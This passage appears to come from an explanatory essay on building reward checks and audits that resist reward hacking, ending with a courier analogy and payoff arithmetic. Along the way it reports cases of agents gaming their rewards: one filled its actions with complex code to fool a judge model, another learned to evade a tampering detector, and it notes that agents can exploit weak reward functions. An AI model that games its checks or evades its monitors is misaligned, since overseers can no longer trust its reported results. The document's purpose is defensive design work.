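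When one model wrote both states and the reward function, the reward function tended to check for the steps the model had used to build the finished state instead of what the task required. The researchers therefore split the work between a generator, which builds the states, and a separate discriminator, which writes the reward function from the task description. The discriminator can inspect both states through a read-only interface but can't see the generator's scripts or working folder, a barrier that ACES lacked.

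The system accepts a task only if it meets five conditions:

1. The script for the starting state runs without error.
2. The script for the finished state runs without error.
3. The reward function gives the finished state a score of 1.
4. It gives the starting state a score of 0.
5. Its code contains none of a list of banned patterns.

The banned patterns include functions that always return a passing score, functions that award points just because a file exists, and comments that describe a check the code never performs. If a task fails, the two models can revise it for up to five rounds. Several language models then vote on whether to keep the task, and another model tries to solve it. These two stages removed about 4,400 tasks.

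The list of banned patterns will miss subtler mistakes. In their work on BenchJack, Wang and colleagues found that fixed searches like this can detect a dangerous function call but are poor at finding errors in scoring logic.

The two required scores are also a fairly weak test. One of the CUA-Gym tasks is to format a column as currency in euros. A reward function that only checks whether the formatting has changed would give the starting state 0 and the finished state 1, as required, but it would also give 1 to a column formatted in dollars. To catch this, a designer can add states that are correct except in one respect, and require a low score for each.

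*Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, tests its verifier by starting with a correct sequence of actions, making changes known to either preserve or destroy its correctness, and checking whether the verifier classifies each result correctly. Such testing matters because, in an earlier training experiment, an agent learned to fill its actions with increasingly complex strings of code, which led the judge model to pass wrong answers. Adding a check on the style of the agent's text stopped this.

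Wang, Lu and colleagues acknowledge that CUA-Gym's rewards depend only on the final state. An agent that deletes a user's files and recreates them gets the same score as one that edits them properly. The barrier makes a bad reward function less likely, but it doesn't stop the agent being trained from exploiting one.

### How often to check

Sometimes the only independent check is too expensive to use every time. A designer can then check a random sample of records and penalise false ones. Let H be the payoff from honest work, G the payoff from a false record that nobody checks, and L the penalty for a false record that somebody does. If the designer checks a share p of the records, an agent that forges one can expect (1 − p)G − pL. Forging stops paying when this is less than H:

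(1 − p)G − pL < H, which gives p > (G − H)/(G + L)

Suppose a false record is worth 10, honest work is worth 4 and the penalty for a false record that is caught is 20. Honest work then scores higher on average only if p, the share of records checked, is more than 6/30, or 0.2. At exactly 0.2, forging averages 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4, the same as honest work. At 0.1, it averages 7.

This calculation assumes that a check always catches a false record and never condemns a true one. Suppose instead that checks catch a share d of false records and wrongly condemn a share f of true ones, with the same penalty. As long as the bottom of the fraction is positive, the condition becomes:

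p > (G − H)/(d(G + L) − f(H + L))

BenchShield flagged 50 of 60 deliberate exploits and wrongly flagged 3 of 50 honest agents on vulnerable tasks. With those error rates, the designer in the example would have to check about 25% of records instead of 20%. If a monitor caught only 42% of cheating, the lowest rate in ImpossibleBench, the designer would have to check about 48%, even if the monitor never flagged an honest agent. If a monitor catches less than 20% of cheating, checking every record isn't enough.

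Designers therefore need to know how often their checks fail, and planted flaws can help them measure this. The wrapper in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* records every use of a planted exploit, so a designer could run the audit on those episodes and count how many it misses. This could underestimate the audit's failure rate, because agents may be easier to catch when they use planted flaws than when they find their own.

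The rule also assumes that the agent can't predict or influence the checks, and that it responds to its average payoff. The second assumption may fail in training if checks are very rare. A big enough penalty makes forging unprofitable on average even if the designer checks only one record in 1,000. But an agent that forges 100 records has about a 90% chance of never receiving the penalty, in which case it can't learn from it. More frequent checks with smaller penalties are safer.

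Training against a check can also teach the agent to evade it, as happened with the tampering detector in REALab. Checks should therefore rely on independently recorded data where possible. If the agent can corrupt its feedback, decoupled approval can sometimes remove the incentive to do so.

### Repairing the courier's rule

The courier from the first section earned 10 points for each entry in a log that it wrote itself. The designer can repair the rule in six steps:

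1. **Move the record.** The doors log each arrival, and the courier can't write to their log. This removes the 1,800 false entries.
2. **Assign the name.** A scanner at the depot records which courier takes each parcel. Nobody enters a name at the door, so the courier can't claim a colleague's deliveries.
3. **Count the right event.** The scorer gives points once per parcel, and only if it arrives at the address on its label. Carrying the same parcel in and out of a door no longer earns 1,200 points.
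4. **Protect the record in transit.** Some doors have no network connection and send their entries through the courier's phone, so each door signs the parcel number, the address and the time. The courier can't alter an entry or invent one, and copying one gains nothing because each parcel counts once. It can still delete entries, but that only loses it points.
5. **Fail closed.** If a door's log is missing, the courier gets no points for that parcel until the door reconnects or the recipient confirms the delivery.
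6. **Check what the log can't show.** The doors record that a parcel arrived, but not whether its contents were intact. The depot picks some hours at random, after they have ended, and phones everyone who received a parcel.

Suppose a careless courier can deliver 6 parcels an hour by throwing them through the doors, and that a phone call always reveals the damage. It earns 60 points instead of the 40 for careful work. With a penalty of 60, the depot has to check more than 20/120, or one hour in six. If it checks one in five, the careless courier averages 36 points:

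| Rule | Best remaining way to cheat | Honest hour | Cheating hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier's own log | Write false entries | 40 | 18,000 |
| Doors' log | Carry one parcel in and out | 40 | 1,200 |
| Each parcel counts once, at its own address | Throw parcels through doors | 40 | 60 |
| The same, with one hour in five checked | Throw parcels through doors | 40 | 36 on average |

If the depot had skipped the earlier steps and relied only on checks of the courier's own log, with the same penalty, it would have had to check more than 99.4% of hours to make false entries unprofitable.
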